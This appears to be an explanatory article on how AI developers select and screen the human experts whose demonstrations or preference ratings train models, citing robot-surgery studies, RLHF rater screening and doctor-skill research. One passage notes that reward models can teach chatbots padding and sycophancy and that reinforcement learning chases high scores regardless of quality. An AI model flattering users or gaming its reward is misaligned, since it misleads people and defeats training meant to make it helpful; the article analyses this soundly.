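# Choosing which human experts an AI should imitate or take feedback from

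## What experts supply to AI training, and why their quality is hard to see

AI systems learn partly from people. Developers record what skilled people do and train a model to do the same, or they show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a model to write the kind that people pick. With both methods, developers have to decide whose behaviour to copy or whose opinion to count. A team building a surgical robot has to choose surgeons, for example, and a company whose chatbot answers medical questions has to choose doctors. These choices are hard because no true score for skill exists, and the records used instead, such as exam results, death rates or agreement with colleagues, can rank people in the wrong order.

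A demonstrator is a person whose actions or answers a model learns to copy. A rater scores or compares a model's outputs. One person can do both jobs. Researchers also use the words annotator, labeller and teacher.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last updated in November 2026, reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that AI preference judgements do about as well as human ones, yet the leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. People are still essential for tasks at the limit of what models can do, and for establishing which answers are right in the first place. This work requires experts, and it is also where poor experts are hardest to spot.

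### Copying demonstrators

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the actions that demonstrators took in given situations. In its plainest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs: a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The model (robotics researchers say "policy") gives each possible action a probability π(*a* | *s*), and training adjusts it to make

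−Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

as small as possible over all the recorded pairs. In other words, the recorded actions should come out as likely as possible. The formula has no term for whether an action was any good.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, mounted small sensor units on ordinary keyhole-surgery instruments and recorded their movements while a surgeon performed appendectomies on four live rabbits. Each training example pairs the camera image and the instruments' position with their movements over the next 1.6 seconds. The team trained a policy on 849 recordings and used it to control two robot arms on four other rabbits. The policy completed the appendectomy in three of them, while the surgeon pressed keys to indicate which phase the operation had reached. In the fourth, a limit in the arm's controller halted the attempt before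 the policy could act, and the team finished by hand.

The team started with 1,003 recordings and discarded 154 because they had lost sensor data, ended early, lacked a label for the surgical phase, or showed things outside the procedure, such as preparing the animal. None of these recordings was removed because the surgery was done poorly. If the surgeon habitually gripped tissue slightly too far from the right spot, the policy would have learned to do the same.

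The policy's own mistakes cause further problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how a slightly misaligned grasp can put a robot in a situation that no demonstrator recorded. A demonstrator who never gets into difficulty may therefore leave the robot with no examples of how to recover.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much weak demonstrators reduce a trained robot's success. Two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two beginners each gave 50 demonstrations per task by remotely steering a simulated robot arm. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded at moving a drinks can into a bin and at fitting a square nut onto a rod. "With memory" means a version of behaviour cloning that also takes recent moments into account.

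| Demonstrations used | Can, plain cloning | Can, with memory | Nut, plain cloning | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the beginners | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| All 200 together | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Results depend a great deal on who demonstrated, especially on the harder task. In the bottom row, adding the beginners' work made plain cloning worse on both tasks, but it seems to have helped the model with memory on the nut task. That gain is uncertain because each figure averages three training runs, which varied by several points. A weak demonstrator can therefore hurt one model and help another, even on the same task.

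### Learning from raters

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The chatbot drafts two replies. One curtly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run tonight. A rater picks the warmer one. Lambert uses this pair of replies to show the kind of stylistic difference that RLHF instils.

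Developers collect a great many such choices and train a second model on them, the reward model, whose job is to predict which outputs raters would prefer. It assigns a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to any reply *y* to a prompt *x*. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

A rater is equally likely to pick either of two replies with equal scores, and picks the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time when it leads by 2. The reward model is trained to give the scores that best fit the raters' recorded choices. The chatbot then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the standard recipe, the chatbot first learns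 to answer questions at all by imitating demonstrators, so one chatbot can learn from both demonstrators and raters.

A rater's random slip does little harm, because other comparisons outweigh it, but a habit can carry over to the chatbot. If raters tend to pick the longer reply when they are unsure, the reward model scores longer replies higher, and the chatbot learns to pad. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models, along with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. The reward model also scores millions of replies that no rater ever read, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards high scores whether or not they reflect quality. A doctor who rates confident dosage advice above cautious advice on fifty prompts can therefore affect replies about drugs that those prompts never mentioned.

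Developers may not have kept the records needed to trace a model's habit back to the expert it came from. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate replies, a label for the preferred reply and often a timestamp. When two raters disagree, the standard method treats the difference as noise around one fixed preference, so it cannot account for one rater knowing more than the other.

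### Why the record misleads

Developers want to select experts by quality, but nobody records quality directly, so they have to infer it. Statisticians call such a quantity latent. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of learning chess from a large set of games when we know who played each game but not which players are grandmasters and which are novices.

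The developer does have a record of results, but results depend on the cases as well as on the expert. An expert's case mix is the difficulty and kind of the cases they handle, compared with those of others. Differences in case mix would do no harm if cases were assigned at random, but they rarely are. Hospitals and managers send hard cases to the people they trust with them. This causes confounding, in which a third factor, here difficulty, affects both who gets the case and how it turns out, so its effect is mistaken for the expert's own. The best surgeon in a region may have the highest death rate because other doctors send that surgeon the sickest patients.

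The quality of raters is also hard to see. A specialist who gets the hardest prompts will disagree with colleagues more than any other rater does, because competent people disagree most on hard prompts. A company that drops the raters who disagree most often would drop the specialist first.

More data does not correct for differences in the difficulty of experts' cases. A surgeon's death rate is more precise after two thousand operations than after fifty, but it is just as unfair if the surgeon's patients were sicker throughout. The remedy is to compare each expert's results with those expected for cases like theirs, which is called risk adjustment, or to control which expert gets which case.

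When a robot learns by imitation, screening surgeons by raw death rate can also remove the examples it needs most. If only one surgeon takes the worst cases, only that surgeon's recordings show how to handle them. A developer who screens out that surgeon loses the best demonstrator and every example of the hardest operations.

### Four kinds of evidence

Credentials are the easiest evidence to collect. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)*, by Oh, Borgioli and colleagues (2024), recorded seven surgeons performing part of a gallbladder removal on pig livers and reported how many procedures each had done, from 65 to 1,500. These counts are useful, but they don't show how well the operations went. Broader facts about a person's background seem even less informative, at least for raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographic, ideological,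 psychological and behavioural traits predict which raters judge inconsistently, and found that they explain little or none of the variation.

Outcomes come closer to what matters, but they also depend on how hard the cases are. Each of the seven surgeons did the task three times, on a new liver each time. Oh and colleagues report that the time taken varied with difficulty, because some livers had decayed more than others and in some the gallbladder was nearly the same colour as the liver. Comparing surgeons by time would therefore partly have reflected which livers they got. Outcomes can also be too coarse. Every demonstration in the can and nut experiments succeeded, including the beginners', so counting successes would have ranked all six operators equal. Many ratings have no outcome to check, because nobody finds out whether the preferred reply was the better one.

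Developers slip "gold questions", tasks with a trusted answer, into raters' ordinary work. Every rater can be given the same ones, so differences in case mix don't distort the comparison. But gold questions don't measure skill on unsettled questions, which is often what the developer is paying an expert for. Coyne (2026) cautions in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when the AI's designers write the gold answers, a high score shows that the rater judges as the designers would, which may or may not be the aim.

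Checking whether raters agree with their peers requires no answer key, only several people judging the same items. But this test can miss a lone rater who is right or a mistake that everybody shares. Coyne also points out that it is the wrong test when raters stand in for a varied public, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to record.

### Why developers average everyone, and when that works

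Most developers do not choose among experts. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe the standard practice for human-labelled training data as majority vote or simple averaging, which counts every label equally and discards the rater's identity. Beliaev and colleagues describe much the same practice in imitation learning. In robotics, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) notes that LeRobot, a toolkit for collecting demonstrations, has no protocol for filtering them. Averaging takes little effort, requires no theory of which experts are good, and works very well under some conditions.

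*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out some of the conditions under which a model can outperform the experts it copies. If *k* experts contribute equally, a model that copies them perfectly learns the average of their probabilities, (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*a* | *s*). Suppose three chess players find the right move in a position with probability 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The model finds it half the time, which is worse than two of the players, and the paper proves that on average a plain copy can never beat its best expert. But a developer can instead have the model always, or almost always, play its most probable move, which is called low-temperature sampling. If the players' mistakes are scattered over many different moves, the right move is still the most probable one, so the model plays it always or almost always.

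Chess models trained only on the games of online players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that whether a model surpasses the players it learned from depends on variety in the data.

The method assumes that the experts' errors are uncorrelated and that all the experts draw their cases from the same distribution, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) explains. If all three chess players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. If only the specialist handles the hard prompts, no other expert's errors can cancel out the specialist's. Ghiasvand and colleagues make the same point about labels in general, noting that there is nothing to aggregate when each item has only one label.

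Averaging also works poorly when good experts are outnumbered. If one rater answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and two others flip coins, the majority verdict is right 70% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first rater alone. Real pools can be that uneven. Ghiasvand and colleagues report that among 4,048 crowd workers who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, agreement with the trusted answers ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when only a few people rated each one. Whether the new verdicts make for a better reward model is an open question. Raj (2026) argues in *PEBS* that when raters use the scale differently, pooling them fits an "average rater" who matches no actual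 person.

Still, selecting demonstrations is only useful if it beats using all of them, which is hard to do. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of automatic methods for picking the best demonstrations from the same six robot operators. On the nut task, the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success against 70.7% for a random half, so selecting by length helped, but using all 300 gave 79.7%. The best selected subset on that task reached 82.4%, though the uncertainty around its advantage over the full set ranges from a slight loss to a gain of about six points. Across the three main combinations of task and model, no selected subset did significantly better than using everything.

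Bad selection did damage. One method that favoured varied movements kept 75 demonstrations, 51 of them from the beginners and two from the experienced pair, and success fell to 41.7%, compared with about 60% for three random draws of the same size. Using everyone is sensible for a developer who has no reliable way to tell experts apart. But the robot operators were close to the ideal case for that approach, because all six did the same tasks and every recording ended in success, whereas surgeons in a hospital don't all treat the same patients.

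## Deciding what a good expert is for the task

Before a developer can tell good experts from poor ones, someone has to decide what the experts should be good at. Coyne finds that papers on RLHF rarely spell this out, and that some treat raters as stand-ins for the company, some as sources of information and some as representatives of the public. A rater who is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another.

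Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe after a night of drinking, and the chatbot names a dose. The developer asks raters whether the reply is harmful.

### What a rater's answer is for

Designers may use raters to extend their own judgement, in which case a good rater answers as the designers would if they had time to read every reply. If the company has a rule against giving doses to anyone who has been drinking, a good rater marks a reply that does so as harmful, even if the dose is safe. A liver specialist who marks it as harmless has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them.

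Raters can instead supply evidence that the designers lack. In that case, the company is paying for the specialist's opinion, and the designers would be foolish to ignore it just because they disagree. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether this dose would injure a drinker's liver. It may also be about what people think, such as whether the public would find the reply irresponsible, and a liver specialist knows no more about that than anyone else.

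Raters can also hold authority. Coyne describes a random panel of the public that acts like a small legislature. It decides whether chatbots should give doses in such circumstances, and the company agrees to abide by its decision. The panel's votes count because its members represent the public, regardless of what they know about the liver.

The table sets out Coyne's advice for each role.

| What raters supply | Whom to select | Is agreement between raters a valid check? | How to combine their answers |
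|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement (extension) | People who answer as the designers would | Yes | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Yes | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of what the public thinks | No | Keep the share who gave each answer |
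| A decision on the public's behalf (authority) | A random, representative panel | No | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

The case for settling factual questions by majority vote goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three raters are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. On a question about public opinion, a majority verdict discards information the developer needs, such as that 30% of people think a reply is irresponsible.

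The word "harmful" doesn't tell raters which job to do. Coyne cites a 2022 OpenAI instruction asking raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could reasonably apply company policy, another a personal view and a third the standards of the community. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters in published studies often agree so little. The developer could ask something narrower:

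- Does this reply break company policy?
- Given what you know, is this dose safe?
- Would most people find this reply irresponsible?
- Should the chatbot be allowed to give this reply?

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. A company that recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its designers no longer has a representative panel. Some mixtures make sense. If the company's policy is simply to follow the medical facts, its designers should pick raters for their medical knowledge, not for thinking like designers. People accept jury verdicts both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly selected citizens, so juries combine evidence with authority.

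To choose a role, Coyne asks what would make an answer right. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so that question calls for evidence. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is largely up to the company. Deciding whether it should take a stance on a political controversy calls for public authority. Many questions about harm combine more than one of these kinds of question, and Coyne recommends splitting them up and giving each part its own raters. For the paracetamol reply, pharmacists could judge the dose while a public panel decides whether the chatbot should answer at all.

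This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the pharmacists' answers relative to the panel's. Coyne replies, correctly, that training on a single reward already involves such a weighting, even if nobody states it, but this doesn't tell the developer what the weights should be. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne calls for experiments on how such design choices affect raters' judgements.

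Even when the task is to supply facts, the obvious signs of knowledge can mislead. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* compared how well groups of people judged whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, and those with little work experience 73%. But only formal qualifications and confidence in one's own diagnoses had a significant effect on accuracy, not years of work or a focus on wound care. The qualified and the confident also agreed with each other most, which is consistent with using agreement to check answers to factual questions. However, this was one narrow visual task, and selecting for confidence would be risky once candidates knew that it counted.

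### Deciding well and operating well

"Medical skill" can also mean several things. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate and then carry out the operation, and the patient's outcome depends on both. In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2013) distinguished these two abilities in doctors who deliver babies.

In their model, *h* stands for how much better off a patient would be with a caesarean than with a vaginal delivery. The doctor cannot see *h*, only an impression of it, *x*, which contains some error. The doctor combines this impression with a prior belief about patients in general, *h*₀:

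estimated *h* = (*B* · *h*₀ + *D* · *x*) / (*B* + *D*)

*B* is the strength of the prior belief and *D* is the precision of the impression, which is the paper's measure of good decision making. Leaving aside the patient's own preference, which the full model includes, the doctor operates if

estimated *h* + *s* + *m* ≥ 0

where *s* is how much better the doctor is at caesareans than at vaginal deliveries, and *m* is the financial gain from operating. An increase in *s* adds the same amount for every patient, so a more skilled operator performs more caesareans on low-risk and high-risk patients alike. An increase in *D* makes the doctor respond more to the patient at hand, which means fewer caesareans for women who don't need them and more for women who do.

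To measure this, Currie and MacLeod used birth certificates from New Jersey for 1997 to 2006. They first fitted a formula that predicts a caesarean from the medical risks on the certificate, such as a breech baby, twins or an earlier caesarean. This gives each woman *i* a risk score *hᵢ*. They then estimated, for each doctor *j*,

P(caesarean) = *F*(*θⱼhᵢ* + *γⱼ*)

where *F* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The intercept *γ* reflects how often the doctor operates in general, and the slope *θ* how closely the doctor's choices follow the patient's risk. The slopes averaged about 1.03, and ran from 0.58 at the first percentile of doctors to 1.49 at the ninety-ninth.

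That range is wide. Suppose two doctors at its extremes both have intercepts of zero and see equal numbers of patients with scores of −2 and +2. The doctor with the flat slope operates on 24% of the low-risk women and 76% of the high-risk women, while the doctor with the steep slope operates on 5% and 95%. Both have an overall caesarean rate of 50%, so a league table of caesarean rates would show no difference between them. Currie and MacLeod remark that a doctor could hit a target rate of one in six by rolling a die to decide each case.

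The measure of procedural skill compares each doctor's rate of bad outcomes among women who almost always have caesareans with the rate among women who almost never do. Bad outcomes include bleeding, seizures, injury to the baby and death within 30 days. Women may choose their doctors by skill, which would distort a direct comparison, so the main estimates use year-to-year changes in the average skill of the doctors practising near each woman's home. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of raising each ability by one standard deviation. It covers 968,748 births and about 1,000 doctors.

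| Improvement | Caesareans, low-risk women | Caesareans, high-risk women | Bad outcomes, low-risk women | Bad outcomes, high-risk women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | −1.6 | +1.9 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Better procedural skill | +1.7 | +3.0 | −4.7 | −7.2 |

For comparison, 10.3% of the low-risk women had caesareans and 11.1% had a bad outcome. Among the high-risk women, the figures were 54.5% and 14.3%. As the model predicts, the caesarean columns show that skilled operators do more caesareans in both groups, while good deciders do fewer on low-risk women and more on high-risk women.

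The outcome columns are harder to interpret. Procedural skill seems to affect outcomes several times as much as decision making does, but skill is measured from bad outcomes, so the two are partly linked by construction. The effect of decision making is a fairer test, but it is only about twice its standard error. Among women having their first birth, better decisions helped those at low risk but made no measurable difference for those at highest risk.

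### Choosing whose decisions to copy

These results matter for imitation learning because the two abilities were only weakly correlated across doctors (0.26). A doctor one standard deviation above average in procedural skill would, on average, be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in decision making.

One doctor might be one standard deviation better than average at operating and one standard deviation worse at deciding whether to operate, while a colleague has the opposite profile. If the estimates hold, the first doctor's high-risk patients have bad outcomes 5.9 percentage points less often than average, and the colleague's high-risk patients have them 5.9 points more often. A developer who ranked the two by outcomes would pick the first doctor, which is the right choice for a robot that copies hand movements but the wrong one for a model that advises on whether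 to operate. That model would learn the doctor's poor decisions and gain nothing from the doctor's dexterity.

A developer may not need the same person to be good at both deciding what to do and doing it. In the rabbit appendectomies, the surgeon still indicated each phase, so the policy mostly had to learn movements. Currie and MacLeod suggest a similar division in hospitals, where one doctor would decide whether to do a caesarean and another would perform it.

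But splitting the work this way can lead to bad recommendations. In their model, a better surgeon should operate more often, so an AI that learned from a brilliant surgeon's choices could recommend too many operations to an average one. Doctors' choices also respond to what each procedure pays, and an AI that copies those choices will reproduce the influence of pay.

If experts' choices are good, a developer can learn from them without any data on outcomes. MacLeod (2016), in *Viewpoint*, imagines doctors who always pick the better treatment. Their records show exactly when to give a treatment, but not how much it helps, because no similar patient goes without it. Learning when to give the treatment also takes less data than estimating how much it helps.

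It is hard to tell whose choices are good. Currie and MacLeod score a doctor's decisions by how closely they follow the risk formula, which is based on what the average doctor does. A doctor who departs from it may know something that isn't on the birth certificate. They answer that such doctors should then have better results, but in New Jersey they had worse ones. They also refitted the formula using only doctors with few bad outcomes, and its ranking of patients had a correlation of 0.99 with the original formula's ranking.

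That defence doesn't hold in every field. MacLeod describes a study of 658,553 heart attack patients in Florida, in which doctors who used invasive procedures more freely got better medical results, even with patients whom doctors at teaching hospitals would usually have treated less invasively. Following standard practice closely would have been a poor sign of good judgement in that setting. The developer therefore needs some data on outcomes to check that the standard is worth following. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2026), in *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes*, write that economists understand doctors' decisions better than they used to, but that applications to improving care are still limited.

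Judgement has more than one part. For example, two radiologists may see a scan equally well but differ in how readily they call it suspicious. The section on assigning cases covers this difference.

### Who gains most, or who is worst off

Skilled experts can also choose cases for different reasons. *Defining Expertise* (Hüyük, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictive expertise, which means acting on how much a person would gain from treatment, from prognostic expertise, which means acting on how the person would fare with or without it. A doctor who prescribes whatever will help a patient most has predictive expertise. A teacher who spends extra time with the weakest pupils, even if others would gain more from it, has prognostic expertise.

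Let *Y*₀ be a person's outcome without treatment, *Y*₁ the outcome with it, and *A* the expert's action. The definitions use entropy, written *H*, which measures how uncertain the action is:

Predictive expertise = 1 − *H*[*A* | *Y*₁ − *Y*₀] / *H*[*A*]

Prognostic expertise = 1 − *H*[*A* | *Y*₀, *Y*₁] / *H*[*A*]

An expert's predictive score is the share of the uncertainty about their action that disappears once we know the gain from treatment, and their prognostic score is the share that disappears once we know the outcomes both with and without treatment. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, and treatment helps half of each group by the same amount. A doctor who treats everyone the treatment would help scores 1 on both measures. A doctor who treats all the severely ill and no one else scores 1 on prognostic expertise but 0 on predictive expertise, because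 knowing whether treatment would help a patient doesn't help us predict whether this doctor will give it. An expert with predictive expertise always has prognostic expertise too, but the reverse isn't always true.

A model trained on the second doctor's choices would learn to treat the sickest patients. The developer may want this, for instance to share help fairly, but those choices are a poor guide to which patients a drug works for.

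Neither kind of expertise is the same as getting good results. Hüyük and colleagues imagine one doctor who relies partly on an irrelevant trait and another who understands the treatment but gives it only when the benefit is very large. They say the misinformed doctor gets better average results, though their numbers give a tie. The cautious doctor scores much higher on predictive expertise, at 1 compared with about 0.16. In practice, nobody can calculate these scores directly, because each patient's outcome is observed either with the treatment or without it, never both. Hüyük and colleagues estimated the scores fairly well in simulations by predicting the missing outcome, but the simulations assumed that the records contained everything the decision maker had taken into account.

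### Writing the target down

A developer can settle most of this on a single page before collecting any data:

1. Write down the question that raters will answer or the action that the model will copy. If it contains two questions, such as whether a dose is safe and whether the chatbot should give it, separate them.
2. For each rating question, state what would make an answer right: company policy, a fact, a community's views or a public decision. Choose the raters, the wording, the checks and the method of combining answers to match.
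3. For demonstrations, state whether the model will copy decisions, their execution or both. If it will only advise, say who will act on the advice and how skilled they are.
4. State whether help should go to those who would gain most or to those who are worst off.
5. Name the outcomes that count, and for whom. In New Jersey, better decisions reduced deaths among the babies of high-risk mothers but led to more complications for those mothers after delivery.
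6. Name the record that would reveal the ability in question. For decisions about caesareans, that is how closely a doctor's choices follow patients' needs. For execution, it is the results among comparable patients.
7. Write down what would rule a candidate out, before looking at any candidate's record.

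## How AI developers recruit and screen raters

AI developers usually hire raters through outside companies. The fullest public accounts of how developers choose raters date from 2022 and 2023.

### Early tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, list four things they looked at:

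- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
- how often the candidate ranked several replies as the researchers did
- how well the candidate answered sensitive prompts, on a scale of 1 to 7
- the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to spot sensitive speech

The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement on the first two and 6 out of 7 on the third, but used their judgement to make the final choice. They asked about cultural groups because the law barred them from hiring by demographic criteria. As Coyne points out, that question fits poorly with the rest of the screening. It brings in people who know things the researchers don't, but selecting for agreement favours people who judge as the researchers do.

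OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether the model would suit people who had not helped train it. The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%. The lower figure doesn't prove that the screening failed, because OpenAI wanted people who notice harmful content, and labellers who all overlook the same problem will agree with each other. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a screening test worked.

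In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a chatbot would also be good judges of its replies. They read samples of conversations by the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They checked ratings only after choosing the workers, who agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. Random choices between two replies would agree 50% of the time.

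Anthropic deliberately allowed some of that disagreement by letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But some of it was probably error. Good writers don't necessarily check facts, and these workers often preferred replies with broken web links, although Anthropic had told them to reward only honest replies.

Meta set the most formal entry exam of the three. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe four tests.

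| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers | 80% agreement with Meta, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | The same preference as Meta's team on more than 26 |
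| 4 | Replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Content managers then read the accepted workers' output, fixed small mistakes and sent back anything that needed major changes. Much of the exam tests writing, so it is better suited to selecting demonstrators than raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI companies have published about their training data, notes that Meta mentions the tests when describing written example answers. The people who supplied Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons may never have taken the tests.

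### Hiring specialists

As models improved, developers began to look for people with professional experience. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, that covers 44 occupations. OpenAI required the professionals who wrote the tasks to have at least four years of experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those accepted had an average of 14 years of experience in their field.

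OpenAI then recruited more people from the same occupations to compare finished work, such as a report or a set of slides, without telling them whether a person or a model had made each piece. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often as these professionals, but on much shorter and simpler tasks, so the two figures don't show which group was better. Still, a developer can hire experienced people, give them an hour per judgement and get frequent disagreement. The graders may also have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Two graders who both disliked AI writing could have agreed for that reason alone.

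These professionals were testing models, and NVIDIA has published more about raters whose choices train reward models. For its first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, candidates had to complete a training course and trial assignments before joining. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA collected three to five independent judgements of each item and threw out the ones that disagreed most.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added separate pools of specialists. Raters of science and mathematics prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software, and raters of prompts in other languages had to be fluent in the language they rated. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), could not record a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence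 or two. They could search the internet but not use a chatbot.

NVIDIA then dropped any pair of replies if at least one rater had marked both as invalid. For each remaining pair, it took the three scores closest to each other and averaged them, or dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five raters score a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. NVIDIA keeps the last three scores, and the dataset records that the second reply is better. This discards the scores of the two raters who strongly preferred the first reply, even if they were the only ones who noticed a factual error in the second.

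The team reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the finished data. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team credits strict recruitment, removal of underperforming raters and filtering, but filtering would raise agreement among almost any group of raters. Kappa was 0.894 for the science specialists, 0.897 for the code specialists and 0.896 for the general pool, which had a lower entry bar. The specialists may well have been better judges of harder prompts, but agreement measured after filtering can't show whether they were.

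The choice of supplier may matter too. Scale AI supplied the general, science and code raters, who tended to give firm verdicts. Translated, a translation company, supplied the multilingual raters, who more often called one reply only slightly better. The NVIDIA team suspects that Scale, perhaps unintentionally, trained its raters to sound more decisive, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

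Projects outside the large American companies have published a few other methods. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, reports that candidates were tested on samples of the work, including correcting the grammar and style of flawed model replies. Those accepted handled only neutral prompts, while toxic and controversial ones went to specially trained annotators from NASK, the institute that had prepared the recruitment test. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), on evaluating Russian-language models, describes an exam in which a supervisor for each subject wrote the tasks and the reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This takes longer than automatic marking, but it lets candidates explain themselves when they have spotted something the supervisor missed.

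### From ranking answers to writing the criteria

Experts increasingly write a list of what a good answer must contain, called a rubric, instead of saying which of two answers is better. For the earlier question about paracetamol after drinking, a pharmacist might award points for asking whether the user has liver disease and deduct points for naming a dose without a daily maximum. A model can then check thousands of replies against the rubric.

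OpenAI used this method for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the scoring criteria.

Rubrics, which list the criteria an answer should meet, became popular because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for experts to write rubrics for such work, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some workers write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others write an ideal answer that meets every criterion. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that current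 models get wrong, so workers also have to invent such requests.

Raters who compare answers have to recognise the better one, but rubric writers have to explain why it is better in terms that someone else can apply, which many skilled people find hard. One recruitment advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language. A rubric writer's mistake also affects more scores than a rater's misjudgement of one pair of replies. If a pharmacist leaves liver disease out of a rubric, every reply that ignores it gets the wrong score.

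### What vendors check

Vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI find most of these raters and advertise their credentials. 凤凰网 reports that Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and that Surge mentions lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says specialists can earn $150 an hour or more. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

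Mercor began as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies, and it still interviews applicants this way. The feature describes the experience of a former journalist and marketing writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya. She turned on her camera and spoke to "Melvin", an AI interviewer with a male voice and no face, who asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software.

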